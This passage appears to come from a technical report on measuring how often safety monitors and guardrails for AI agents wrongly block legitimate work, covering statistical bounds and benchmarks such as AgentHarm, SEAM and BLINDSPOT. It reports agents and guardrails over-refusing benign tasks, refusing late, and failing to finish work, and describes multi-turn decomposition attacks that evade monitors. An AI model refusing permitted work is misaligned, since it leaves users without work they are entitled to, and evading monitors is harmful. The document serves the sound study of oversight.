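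The results also depend on how Brown and colleagues define harmful. The attack tasks come from benchmarks of security exercises, many of them capture-the-flag puzzles, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden string. Their policy forbids these tasks but allows ordinary programming and defensive security work. They adopted it to study realistic attacks, and they do not claim that a real service should refuse such exercises. If the policy allowed these exercises, every conversation labeled harmful would be benign, and every refusal would be a false positive.

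The second judge's instructions include a warning that the policy is conservative and can block legitimate defensive work. The benign traffic consisted of general coding and web tasks, with no matched set of defensive security work, so the false-positive rates of 1 to 4% apply to ordinary users. They do not measure how often the monitor would stop a team of defenders, such as the 45 agents that searched open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Such a team's sessions would resemble one another and accumulate suspicion as an attack's would.

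## How many benign controls a claim needs

The precision estimates for the company assumed that the whole-plan reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary runs. If the true figure were 0.2%, precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 would fall from 4.8% to 3.1%. Those two rates cannot be distinguished with a small test. With 50 controls, the lowest false-positive rates (FPRs) a test can record are 0% and 2%, and 0% is the likely result at either true rate.

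### What zero false positives allows

A monitor that wrongly blocks one legitimate job in twenty has a 95% chance of allowing any one benign control, and a 0.95⁸, or 66%, chance of allowing all of a set of eight. A clean result on eight controls is therefore quite compatible with a false-positive rate of 5%.

The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, shows how high the rate could be. If the true FPR is f, then n independent controls all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of f at which that probability falls to a chosen level α:

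upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

For a one-sided 95% bound, α is 0.05. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% risk of error between its two ends, so α is 0.025 and the upper bound is a little higher. Evaluators use both, and they should state which one they are reporting.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the one-sided bound. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/n once n reaches a few dozen. For the two-sided bound, the numerator is about 3.7.

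| Controls, none flagged | 3/n | One-sided 95% bound | Two-sided 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38% | 31% | 37% |
| 50 | 6.0% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 180 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Three of these rows match published results. Ahad and colleagues used eight controls, and their plan reviewer cleared them all. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used 50 to test a defence that steers an agent away from harmful actions, and a paper on a screen for genome-editing plans used 180. All three papers could report a false-positive rate of 0%, but clearing eight controls is consistent with a monitor that blocks more than a third of legitimate work.

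Medical researchers faced this problem earlier, with complications that had not yet occurred in a small trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that zero observed events does not mean zero risk. The usual interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails here because the standard error of a set of zeros is zero.

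A percentage without a count is even less informative. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audited AI developers' published evaluations, points out that "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule may not mean zero events. For example, two false flags in 500 controls is a rate of 0.4%, which rounds to 0%.

### Showing a rate below 0.1%

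To show with one-sided 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs 2,995 independent controls with no false positives. A single false positive raises the requirement to about 4,700. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing agents that operate computer networks, sets its sample size the same way. To support the claim that damage occurs in under 1% of runs, it needs a few hundred runs in each condition.

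With the minimum of 2,995 controls, a good monitor can easily fail, because even one false flag puts the bound above 0.1%. A monitor with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, would avoid false flags only 22% of the time, and one with a true FPR of 0.01% would do so only 74% of the time. With 10,000 controls, the bound stays below 0.1% for up to four false flags, so the monitor with a true FPR of 0.01% would pass more than 99% of the time.

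Kaur (2026) asks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* how far a clean result should shift an evaluator's belief between two possible rates. The paper concerns harmful outputs, but the arithmetic is the same for false flags. Suppose an evaluator thinks a monitor's FPR is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 458 controls would make the lower rate ten times as likely as the higher one. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 controls is weak evidence, moving the odds of the higher rate against the lower only from 1:1 to 0.77:1.

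Kaur adds that even a large sample of test inputs must represent those in deployment, so 3,000 clean stock reports would provide no evidence about audits.

### The control sets of BioFirewall

*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that checks genome-editing plans before anyone carries them out. The software can allow a plan, flag it for human review or refuse it, and a session monitor looks for problems that emerge only across several calls. The paper gives a count for each set of benign controls and the assumptions behind its main bound.

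| Benign controls | Number | Result | 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes with no recorded hazard | 605 | 6.8% wrongly flagged | About 5% to 9%, two-sided |
| Legitimate research plans | 288 | None refused | At most 1.03%, one-sided |
| Benign sessions of several calls | 180 | None flagged | At most 2.0%, two-sided |

Mahaboob Ali and colleagues calculated the bound of 1.03%, and the other bounds follow from the counts.

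The benchmark's documentation gave the rate of 6.8% but not the number of genes, so the researchers calculated the denominator of 605 from other totals. They started with 1,496 labelled genes and subtracted 771 classed as hazardous and 120 in a separate group that the screen is right to flag. The way the 605 were selected probably understates the screen's false-positive rate. To qualify, a gene had to be absent from both the independent hazard labels and a list of cancer genes that the screen itself consults. If that list included a harmless gene by mistake, the screen might flag the gene, but this would not count as a false positive.

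The research plans test only for refusals. In one of the paper's examples, the software sends a routine experiment to a human reviewer, which would count as a flag but not a refusal. The absence of refusals therefore doesn't show that legitimate researchers would proceed without interruption.

A bigger problem is that the 288 plans come from three templates. Of these plans, 280 differ only in the gene name, seven differ only in a length, and the third template produced a single plan. The bound of 1.03% treats all 288 as independent. If the three templates are the independent units, the same formula gives 63.2%. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues publish both figures and claim no guarantee for real use. They also note that 1.03% is slightly above a 1% ceiling. Adding eleven more gene names to the main template would have brought the calculated bound under 1% but added almost no information about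 how the software treats other kinds of research.

A program randomly generated the 180 sessions, 60 in each of three categories. The result of zero false flags came from a single seed, the number that starts the random generator. When the researchers tried 20 seeds, one category had one false flag among its 60 sessions at 12 of the seeds, while the other two categories had none at any seed. The affected category therefore had 12 false flags in 1,200 sessions, or 1%. This rate is compatible with the bound of 2.0%, but the original result alone does not show that false flags occur or in which category.

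An earlier variant of the rule for that category flagged 21.7% of benign sessions. If the developers chose the final rule because it performed well on these controls, its low false-positive rate partly reflects tuning. New controls from a different generator would give a fairer estimate.

### Variants of one scenario

Test designers often make variants of a scenario by changing names, dates or wording, because new scenarios take a lot of work to write. Suppose the company writes 30 audit scenarios and makes ten variants of each. If the whole-plan reviewer misreads the permission in one variant, it will probably misread it in several of the others, so the 300 controls give a less precise estimate of the false-positive rate than 300 unrelated ones would.

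The intra-scenario correlation, ρ, measures how alike the verdicts within a scenario are. It is 0 when variants of one scenario agree no more often than unrelated controls, and 1 when they always agree. With m variants per scenario, the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the estimate, is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, and the 300 controls are equivalent to 300 / 3.7, or about 81, independent ones. With no false flags, the one-sided bound is then about 3.6%, rather than the 1.0% it would be for 300 independent controls. Adding variants soon stops helping, because at this correlation 30 scenarios can never be equivalent to more than 30 / 0.3, or 100, independent controls, however many variants each has. If scenarios differ in how many variants they have, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier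 Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using the average number in the formula as a reasonable approximation.

A correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for clustering tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. The correction varies so much between tests that it has to be estimated from data.

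Resampling by scenario means the evaluator doesn't have to estimate ρ separately. The evaluator draws at random from the 30 scenarios 30 times, allowing repeats, keeps all ten variants of each scenario drawn, and recalculates the FPR. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated FPRs forms the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this approach, resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

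If the reviewer wrongly flags 24 of the 300 controls, six in each of four scenarios, the FPR is 8%. Treating all 300 controls as independent gives an interval of about 5% to 12%, while resampling by scenario gives about 2% to 16%. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, since the false flags come from only four scenarios.

Resampling fails when the monitor flags nothing, because every resample also contains zero flags. The evaluator also cannot estimate ρ from identical verdicts. The evaluator can instead borrow a correlation from a similar test or from the monitor's suspicion scores, which may vary even when no score crosses the threshold. Another option is to publish two bounds, as Mahaboob Ali and colleagues do, one counting every variant and the other counting only the scenarios. With no flags, the company's one-sided bounds would be 1.0% and 9.5%.

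### Comparing two monitors on the same controls

Comparing two monitors usually takes fewer controls than measuring either one precisely, provided both are run on the same cases. Some audits are hard for any monitor to classify, and using the same audits for both removes that source of variation from the comparison.

McNemar's test compares two monitors on the same controls, using only the controls on which they disagree. Suppose the whole-plan reviewer wrongly flags 8 of 100 audit emails and a rival flags 16. If both flag the same seven emails, the reviewer alone flags one and the rival alone flags nine. If the two were equally prone to false flags, each of those ten disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as nine to one would then occur only about 2% of the time, so this result is fairly good evidence that the reviewer's FPR is lower.

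That answer depends on how many emails tripped both monitors, as well as on the totals. If only one did, the reviewer alone would flag seven and the rival alone fifteen. A split at least this uneven occurs in about 13% of sets of 22 coin tosses, so the same totals of 8 and 16 would be much weaker evidence. Readers cannot run the test if a report gives only the two FPRs, but they can if it also publishes both monitors' verdicts for each control.

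McNemar's test assumes that the controls are independent, so it overstates the evidence when they are variants of a few scenarios. The evaluator can instead calculate the difference between the monitors' results on each control and resample those differences by scenario. Miller gives an equivalent formula for the standard error. The software library *evalci* (2026) implements paired and clustered methods for comparing evaluations of language models.

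When both monitors review every scenario, it would be a mistake to widen the interval for the difference between them by the ordinary design effect. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about models that all answer the same prompts. Grouping by prompt makes comparisons between those models more precise, so the adjustment "would correct in the wrong direction".

Language-model monitors also add random variation. *evalci* notes that a model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. A useful check is to run one monitor twice on all the controls and apply the same comparison to the two runs, since any difference between them is random. Averaging repeated runs can reduce this variation, but it doesn't increase the number of scenarios.

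The evaluator should run the same paired comparison on the harmful cases, because the monitor with the lower FPR may just flag fewer cases of both kinds.

### Which sample answers which question

Matched pairs test whether a monitor can distinguish harm from legitimate work that resembles it. A hundred pairs are enough to show that the keyword filter can't, since it flags 75 of the 100 controls, but too few to measure a low false-positive rate precisely. The reviewer flags 8 of 100, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of roughly 3.5% to 15%. Even with no false positives, bringing the upper bound below 0.1% would take about 3,000 different scenarios, each with its own permissions and records, and few teams could write that many without using templates.

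Background traffic can supply enough benign controls. The company already has the runs, and people need to examine only those the monitor flags, because an unflagged run cannot be a false positive. A few unnoticed harmful runs among thousands of benign ones barely change the denominator of the false-positive rate. The runs still need to come from many users, tasks and dates, because a report scheduled every night produces nearly identical runs, just as a template does.

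Even 3,000 ordinary runs leave considerable uncertainty about the false-positive rate. If the reviewer wrongly flagged three of them, the observed rate would be 0.1%, with a two-sided interval from 0.02% to 0.29%. With the other assumptions in the earlier calculation unchanged, precision would be 8.2% at the lower limit and 2.4% at the upper limit.

When a monitor is already running, the company can estimate precision by having people label a random sample of the runs it flags. This doesn't require a base rate or an FPR. If 5 of 100 flagged runs are harmful, precision is 5%, with a two-sided interval of roughly 1.6% to 11%. If 48 of 1,000 are harmful, the interval narrows to about 3.6% to 6.3%. The sample has to be random because reviewers who start with the most suspicious flags will overestimate precision. If many flags come from one user or one recurring job, the evaluator should resample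 by user or job here too.

Recall cannot be calculated from labelled flags alone, because they exclude the harmful runs that the monitor missed. With 90 correct flags out of 1,880, the reviewer's precision is 4.8% whether its recall is 90% or 10%.

In the earlier example of a million runs, a recall of 50% would mean that 90 of the 998,120 unflagged runs were harmful, or about 1 in 11,000. By the rule of three, auditors would have to examine about 33,000 unflagged runs and find none harmful before they could say with 95% confidence that recall is above 50%.

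## What published tests show about over-flagging

Most published evidence on over-flagging comes from tests of a single agent on a few dozen to a few hundred benign tasks. These tests show that several safeguards stop a sizeable share of legitimate work when it resembles harm, but the samples are too small to establish a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

### One agent with a guardrail

AgentHarm (2024) includes benign counterparts to its malicious tasks. They require similar tools and steps but have legitimate goals, so they are loosely matched controls. A grader gives partial credit for each requirement the agent meets, on both harmful and benign tasks.

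Sun and colleagues ran four agents on these tasks without a guardrail and with each of three guardrails. The first, ToolSafe, rates each tool call before the agent makes it and, if the call looks risky, prompts the agent to try something safer. The second uses ToolSafe's rating model, TS-Guard, inside Sun and colleagues' own framework, which instructs the agent to revise or abandon a plan. The third uses their own model, Tri-Guard, which chooses whether the agent should proceed, revise its plan or refuse. The table gives the share of benign tasks that each agent refused.

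| Agent | No guardrail | ToolSafe | TS-Guard in the new framework | Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.1% | 24.4% | 19.3% | 17.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.1% | 22.2% | 14.8% | 19.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 10.2% | 19.9% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.0% | Not tested | 11.9% | 13.6% |

Refusals rose in all eleven combinations of agent and guardrail. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 176, the size of AgentHarm's public test set, which contains four versions of each of 44 base tasks. If the four versions always produced the same verdict, the 17.0% for Qwen3-32B with Tri-Guard would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with 6 if all 176 tasks were independent. The wider margin is too large to rank the guardrails, but the rise from 1.1% to 17.0% is still far too large to be chance.

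Whether the extra refusals are worth it depends on the agent. Tri-Guard raised Qwen3-32B's refusals of harmful tasks from 11% to 89%, with 28 additional benign refusals. GPT-5.1 already refused 77% of the harmful tasks on its own, and with Tri-Guard it refused 7 more harmful tasks and 17 more benign ones. Its harm score fell from 21.7 to 13.7 out of 100, but its combined score for safety and helpfulness also dropped slightly, from 80.3 to 79.7. For a company that already uses a cautious model, a guardrail may not justify the extra refusals as it did with Qwen3-32B.

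Sun and colleagues also separate refusal from failure by reporting the average score on the benign tasks the agent did not refuse. With ToolSafe, the Qwen agent's overall score fell from 86.3 to 54.3. Refusals explain only about half of the drop, because its score on the tasks it attempted also fell, from 87.0 to 64.7. The other two agents tested with ToolSafe lost about 27 points on attempted tasks. With Tri-Guard, the Qwen agent's overall score fell to 72.5, but its score on attempted tasks fell only to 85.4, so nearly all the loss came from refusals. These comparisons are inexact because the attempted tasks are a different and possibly easier set in each case.

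The same figures suggest that some refusals came late. Sun and colleagues write that a refused benign task scores zero, but if so, ToolSafe's overall score with the Qwen agent would be about 48.9, not 54.3. The refused tasks seem to have scored about 22 points on average, probably because the agent sometimes completed a few steps before it declined. A late refusal leaves the user with a half-finished task, which can be worse than a refusal at the start.

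The guardrail's training greatly affected how often the agent refused benign tasks. When Sun and colleagues replaced Tri-Guard with the general-purpose model they had trained it from, the Qwen agent refused 65 of the 176 benign tasks. Letting that model reason before each verdict raised benign refusals to 75 but raised refusals of harmful tasks only from 172 to 173.

The agent with Tri-Guard performed nearly as well as the agent alone on 51 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, with no attack present. An evaluator who tested only those tasks would have concluded that Tri-Guard barely reduces the agent's performance.

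### A benign twin for every task

AgentHarm changes the whole goal between the harmful and benign versions of a task, whereas SEAM, a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, changes a single fact, as in the hot tub booking. SEAM has 600 scenarios, each with a harmful and a benign version. The booking site's log records what the agent confirmed. The main results use the 450 scenarios in which an agent that follows the normal route through the task comes across every relevant fact.

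Two annotators agreed almost every time that the benign twins are benign. Without knowing which version they were reading, they would have completed the benign task in 71 of 72 judgments and carried out the harmful task as requested in none of 144.

SEAM's main test has no separate monitor, so any unnecessary stop is over-refusal by the agent. The commercial models rarely did harm, but most left a good deal of benign work undone.

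| Agent and reasoning effort | Harm carried out | Benign twin completed | Benign twin stopped | Benign twin never finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 78.4% | 20.9% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, none | 0.7% | 65.5% | 32.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0.2% | 41.8% | 23.8% | 34.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 3.6% | 83.6% | 5.6% | 9.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 0.2% | 24.2% | 1.1% | 74.7% |

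An agent "never finished" if it ran out of steps or produced no valid action. GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort looks almost perfectly safe on the harmful tasks, but it reached the step limit in 93% of them and failed to finish three quarters of the benign twins. It hardly ever refused, so counting refusals would not have revealed the problem either.

The other general-purpose models completed 92 to 99.6% of the benign twins and carried out the harm in 17.5 to 91.6% of harmful tasks. The lowest harm rate among them, 17.5%, came from a build of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at high effort, which completed 93.0% of the twins. From those totals, its pair score must lie between 76% and 83%. That range overlaps the 80 to 84% for GPT-6.1 Sol at low effort and includes the 78% for Claude Opus 5.5. But a lost booking and a dangerous one lower the pair score equally, and a clinic would have good reason to prefer the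 model that did no harm.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models as monitors, showing them all the pages from a task and asking whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning, the models returned "stop" for 90 to 97% of harmful tasks and 9 to 15% of their benign twins. Without reasoning, they returned "stop" for 62 to 73% of harmful tasks and 38 to 44% of the twins. For these models, reasoning increased detection and reduced false alarms, the opposite of its effect on the untrained guardrail in the AgentHarm test. The two tests used different tasks and models, so neither result supports a general rule about reasoning.

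A simpler safeguard is to add a sentence to the agent's standing instructions telling it to check the screen for anything that makes the action unsafe. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning, this lowered the harmful rate by 22.1 percentage points and the benign completion rate by 5.4. With reasoning, the two rates fell by 21.7 and 2.7 points.

That trade-off looks good because SEAM contains equal numbers of harmful and benign tasks. In the earlier example of a million company runs, benign runs that resembled the harmful ones outnumbered them by 100 to 1. At that ratio, without reasoning, the company would lose about 24 legitimate jobs for each harm the sentence prevented. With reasoning, it would lose about 12. A company might well accept that loss to protect a patient, but perhaps not a mailing list.

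### Longer conversations

An attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns with one agent is closer to composed harm than a single malicious request is, because the safeguard has to combine evidence from different messages.

Dai and colleagues built ReDiR for such attacks. Before each action, ReDiR condenses the conversation into a short internal signal that steers the model away from harmful actions. They compared it with ToolShield, which gives the agent written lessons from earlier safety trials of its tools, and with MAGE, which keeps a running safety memory and uses a second model to check each action. The table shows how many benign tasks each system refused at any point.

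| Tool environment | Benign tasks | ReDiR | ToolShield | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL database | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Terminal | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Notion workspace | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MAGE's refusal rates of 30% on database tasks and 20% on terminal tasks come from five refusals in total. The database rate is three refusals in ten tasks, which gives a two-sided 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. In all five cases where MAGE and ReDiR disagreed, MAGE refused and ReDiR did not. If each were equally likely to be the one that refused, all five disagreements would go the same way about 6% of the time. The results suggest that MAGE refuses more often, but they do not establish by how much.

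The result also depends on the version of MAGE, which Dai and colleagues trained themselves, with a small model, on 55 harmful tasks that all involved files. It made no false refusals on file tasks, only on tasks with unfamiliar tools. ReDiR used the same 55 tasks, so the comparison of how well the defences transfer is fair, but a company that trained MAGE on its own database might see a lower false-refusal rate.

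The way Dai and colleagues chose ReDiR's settings weakens its result of zero false refusals. They compared possible settings on benign tasks from three of the same four environments and kept ones that produced no false refusals there. When they used a smaller model to produce the safety signal, false refusals rose from 2 of 40 tasks to 18 after they doubled the signal's length, then fell back to 2 after they doubled it again. Over-refusal can evidently change sharply after a modest technical adjustment, so developers need to measure it again after each one.

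Refusal counts can also miss a drop in the number of benign tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, an agent built on the model Ministral-3-8B completed 56.7% of benign tasks without a defence, 54.5% with ReDiR and 41.2% with ToolShield, although ToolShield caused no needless refusals in the 50-task test. With Qwen3.5-9B, the agent completed 83.5% without a defence, 69.1% with MAGE and 88.7% with ReDiR.

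The 50 benign tasks come from some of the same tool environments as the attacks, but Dai and colleagues report results by environment, not by pair. The test can show that a defence disrupts ordinary database work, but it is less informative about whether the defence blocks, for example, an authorized deletion that looks just like a malicious one.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) addresses that gap with "safe twins". The benchmark has 35 scenarios and 22 families of attack, with conversations averaging 14.7 turns. In one scenario, a finance analyst asks the agent to summarize a confidential report and later to send it to someone outside the company without approval. In the safe twin, the analyst asks to send the same report to an authorized colleague. Both the recipient and the permission change, so this pair is less closely matched than the one with the expired audit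 permission, but the rest of the task stays much the same.

Asif and colleagues sort each run into one of five outcomes.

- Safe completion means that the agent finished permitted work.
- Correct refusal means that it declined something the policy forbids.
- Unsafe completion means that it carried out a forbidden action.
- Over-refusal means that it blocked permitted work or imposed a restriction with no basis in the policy, such as demanding an approval that nobody requires.
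- An indeterminate run is one in which a tool or the test environment failed before the agent's behaviour could be judged.

The refusal "I can't share this file without approval" can be correct or an over-refusal, depending on the policy and the state of the approval record. When those records are not enough to tell, a language model judges whether the refusal was justified, and people review its low-confidence judgments. Counting indeterminate runs separately prevents failures caused by a broken file-sharing service from being recorded as over-refusals.

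Asif and colleagues report over-refusal rates of 6 to 32% on safe twins across 13 models. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the unsafe action in 4% of adversarial runs but completed 74% of the twins. Mistral Large 3 had the highest rates of both unsafe completion (58%) and over-refusal (32%), which suggests that its refusals had little to do with the policy.

These numbers need checking before anyone relies on them. Llama-3.3-70B is reported to have completed 98% of the safe twins and over-refused 9%. No run can have both outcomes, yet the rates add up to 107%, which is too high to be a rounding error. For all 13 models, the over-refusal rate on the twins is also exactly one percentage point lower than the rate on benign runs in general. Separate measurements of 13 models would rarely all show the same difference. Asif and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and for now their way of classifying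 outcomes is more useful than the rates.

### Teams of agents

The broadest comparison of agent teams measures their performance on legitimate work but not over-refusal. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) summarize their paper *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, which adapted three single-agent misuse tests to 13 arrangements of agents. The arrangements varied in how the agents divided the work, which agents could communicate with each other and how much each could see of the others' history. The tests covered web browsing, desktop use and coding.

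Each environment had a separate set of benign tasks to measure legitimate performance. In the browsing test, the teams built on GPT-4o completed 81 to 98% of benign tasks and 3 to 38% of harmful ones. A designer could not have told from the benign scores which teams would complete more of the harmful tasks.

In a mesh, where agents talk directly to one another without a coordinator, the team completed only 7% of harmful browsing tasks, against 31% for a team whose messages all went through a coordinator. But the mesh also completed only 81% of benign tasks, while the other two communication patterns completed 95 to 98%. Its agents may have refused legitimate requests, since each could see the whole objective and decline, or they may have coordinated badly with nobody in charge. Hagag and colleagues report benign success but not benign refusals, so their summary doesn't show which explanation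 is right, and each would need a different remedy.

Even a count of refusals would not have shown whether a team refuses legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, because the benign tasks do not match the harmful ones. The benign code tasks came from BigCodeBench, a general programming test. One harmful task asks for a program that floods a computer with network packets. A matched control might ask for the same traffic generator to test a server that the requester owns, with written permission. A team that refused every request involving packet floods could still do well on ordinary programming problems, and its benign score would not show that it had refused the legitimate server test.

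Benign tasks can also fail as controls because they are too hard. In the desktop test, the teams completed almost none of the benign tasks, so a safeguard could have blocked every one without lowering the score. Hagag and colleagues therefore leave this environment out of their comparison of safety and performance.

They did not test monitors or policy checks either. For safeguards on teams, the main evidence that uses matched controls is still the permission pairs from Zhang and colleagues and the small set of compliant plans from Ahad and colleagues.

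### Applying single-agent results to teams

Single-agent tests are a reasonable guide to the kinds of error a safeguard will make with a team of agents. A safeguard that reacts to sensitive topics will probably do so whether one agent or four handle the material. The distinction between refusing a job and doing it badly also applies to teams.

The rates do not carry over to teams, which have more points at which an agent can refuse. Hagag and colleagues found that splitting the roles on harmful coding tasks cut refusals at the planning stage to about 14%, but refusals by later agents rose to as much as 39%. If benign refusals shift in the same way, they will tend to come after other agents have done their part. At the company, the claims worker might decline to release its list when the coordinator already has the names and purchases.

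There is also no simple correction for the number of agents. In the browsing test, a standalone agent completed 10% of harmful tasks and a team with two specialists completed 38%. In the coding test, completion of harmful tasks fell from 25.6% to 17.5% as the number of agents grew from two to four. Since the effect on harmful tasks reversed between environments, the effect on benign tasks may too.

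Zhou and colleagues put the same sentence about a hazard either in the user's instruction or in an email that the agent read on screen. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning carried out the harm in 7.6% of runs when the sentence was in the instruction and in 58.3% when it was in the email. Agents in a team often learn important facts from one another instead of from the user. If they give those messages less weight, they may also overlook a permission that makes a job legitimate. This is a guess, because the experiment tested warnings and not permissions, but a test with a team of agents could check it.

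### Benign parts are not benign compositions

Some tests of composed harm include evidence that the separate parts look harmless. Xie and colleagues, for example, ran agent skills one at a time before chaining them. MT-AgentRisk, the source of the attacks in the ReDiR study, splits each harmful job into requests that each look innocent on their own. These checks confirm that the harm comes from the combination, but they do not measure a false-positive rate.

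In the customer-record example, a monitor that blocks every join would make no errors on the three separate lists, but it would block every joined record that the auditors are entitled to receive. The evaluator can detect this problem only by including complete, legitimate joins in the test.

Flags on the separate parts are also hard to interpret. The parts come from harmful cases, so a monitor that flags the third request in an attack may be giving a useful early warning. Counting that flag as a false positive because the request looks harmless on its own would penalize the monitor for using context.

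The tests differ considerably in what they offer as controls.

| Test | Setting | Benign cases | Relation to the harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | One agent | Benign counterparts | Loosely matched, with a different goal |
| SEAM | One agent, several screens | A twin for every task | Matched, with one fact changed |
| BLINDSPOT | One agent, many turns | General benign tasks, and twins for selected scenarios | Partly matched |
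| MT-AgentRisk as used for ReDiR | One agent, many turns | None among its 365 attacks, 50 tasks added | Unmatched |
| Pramod and colleagues | One agent, many turns | Benign runs for both types of attack | Loosely matched for decomposition, closely for injection |
| Brown and colleagues | Many accounts | General coding and web conversations | Unmatched |
| Hagag and colleagues | Teams of agents | Separate tasks for each environment | Unmatched |
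| Ahad and colleagues | A coordinator's plans | Policy-compliant plans | Matched for some attacks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Teams of agents | The same actions with permission | Matched, with the permission changed |

### Refusals in production

Developers sometimes publish refusal rates from their own services, which are much lower than the rates on matched controls. *Constitutional Classifiers*, from 2025, reports that its classifiers increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 paper on a later version, reports a refusal rate of 0.05%.

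The two figures measure slightly different things, since the 2025 figure is an increase over the unprotected model and the 2026 figure is a rate. Neither is strictly a false-positive rate, because some of the refused requests may have been harmful. When harmful requests are rare, the refusal rate on all traffic is close to the false-positive rate and is a good estimate of how often ordinary users are refused by the safeguard.

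Like any rate measured on background traffic, the 0.05% figure can hide frequent refusals of legitimate work that resembles harm. If 1% of traffic closely resembled the forbidden material, the classifiers could refuse up to 5% of it without the overall rate exceeding 0.05%. If only one request in 2,000 resembled it, they could refuse every such request and still have the same overall rate. The gap between the 2025 classifiers' error rates on easier and harder chemistry questions shows how far the rate can vary even within a subject.

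These classifiers guard conversations with a chatbot, so the production figures do not cover work that several agents combine. A comparable figure for composed harm would be the share of complete team runs that a safeguard stops. To interpret it, readers would also need to know how many of those runs combine data or tools the way the harmful cases do.

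## Choosing a threshold and reporting the result

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 19 of every 20 flags from the whole-plan reviewer would be false. The monitor may still be worth running, because one leaked health record could cost the company far more than 20 unnecessary checks. Whether it is depends on what a false alarm costs, what a correct flag prevents and how the company responds to a flag.

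### When a flag is worth acting on

Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces the usual rule to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) show how the rule is derived in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*.

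For a monitor, let p be the probability that a flagged run is harmful and C the cost of acting on a benign run. Let B be the loss avoided by acting on a harmful run, minus the cost of acting. Acting gains pB on average and costs (1 − p)C, so it pays when pB exceeds (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + B)

If B is 99 times C, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1%. This is the main argument for tolerating false positives. For tuberculosis, for example, the calculated threshold for treatment is about 2 to 3%, because failing to treat the disease does much more harm than treating someone who doesn't have it. At that threshold, doctors would treat 33 to 50 people for each one who was ill.

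When researchers asked doctors directly, however, most said they would not treat below a probability of 20 to 50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. A security team that expects blame for a leak but not for a delayed audit might give more weight to the harm it fails to prevent. Writing down the assumed weights lets other people dispute them.

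Suppose that reviewing a flagged run costs the company 20 dollars. At 4.8% precision, reviewers examine about 21 runs for each harmful one, so review pays if finding a harmful run averts a loss of more than about 420 dollars. The formula gives the same answer, because C is 20 dollars and B is the averted loss minus 20 dollars, which makes the threshold 20 dollars divided by the averted loss.

The 4.8% is an average across different kinds of flag, so the rule works better when the company applies it to each kind separately. Of the 1,880 flags in the earlier example, 990 came from ordinary work such as stock reports. Reviewing those would cost $19,800 and find no harmful runs, because every harmful run in the example sends out a joined customer record, which these runs do not. Reviewing only the other 890 would cost about $200 per harmful run found.

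Reviewing everything is not always justified, even when missed harm is considered much worse than a false alarm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tested a guard on 125 actions by coding agents and counted a missed forbidden action as 50 times worse than a false alarm. Sending almost every action to a person gave the lowest total penalty. But Turan chose that ratio, and 83 of the 125 actions were ones that a person should have approved or blocked. At the company, where 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, reviewing every run would cost $200,000 per harmful run.

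### Who pays for false alarms

Reviewers have limited time. If each review takes 15 minutes, 1,880 flags would occupy about three people full time for a month. The 420-dollar figure also assumes that reviewers always recognize harm when they see it.

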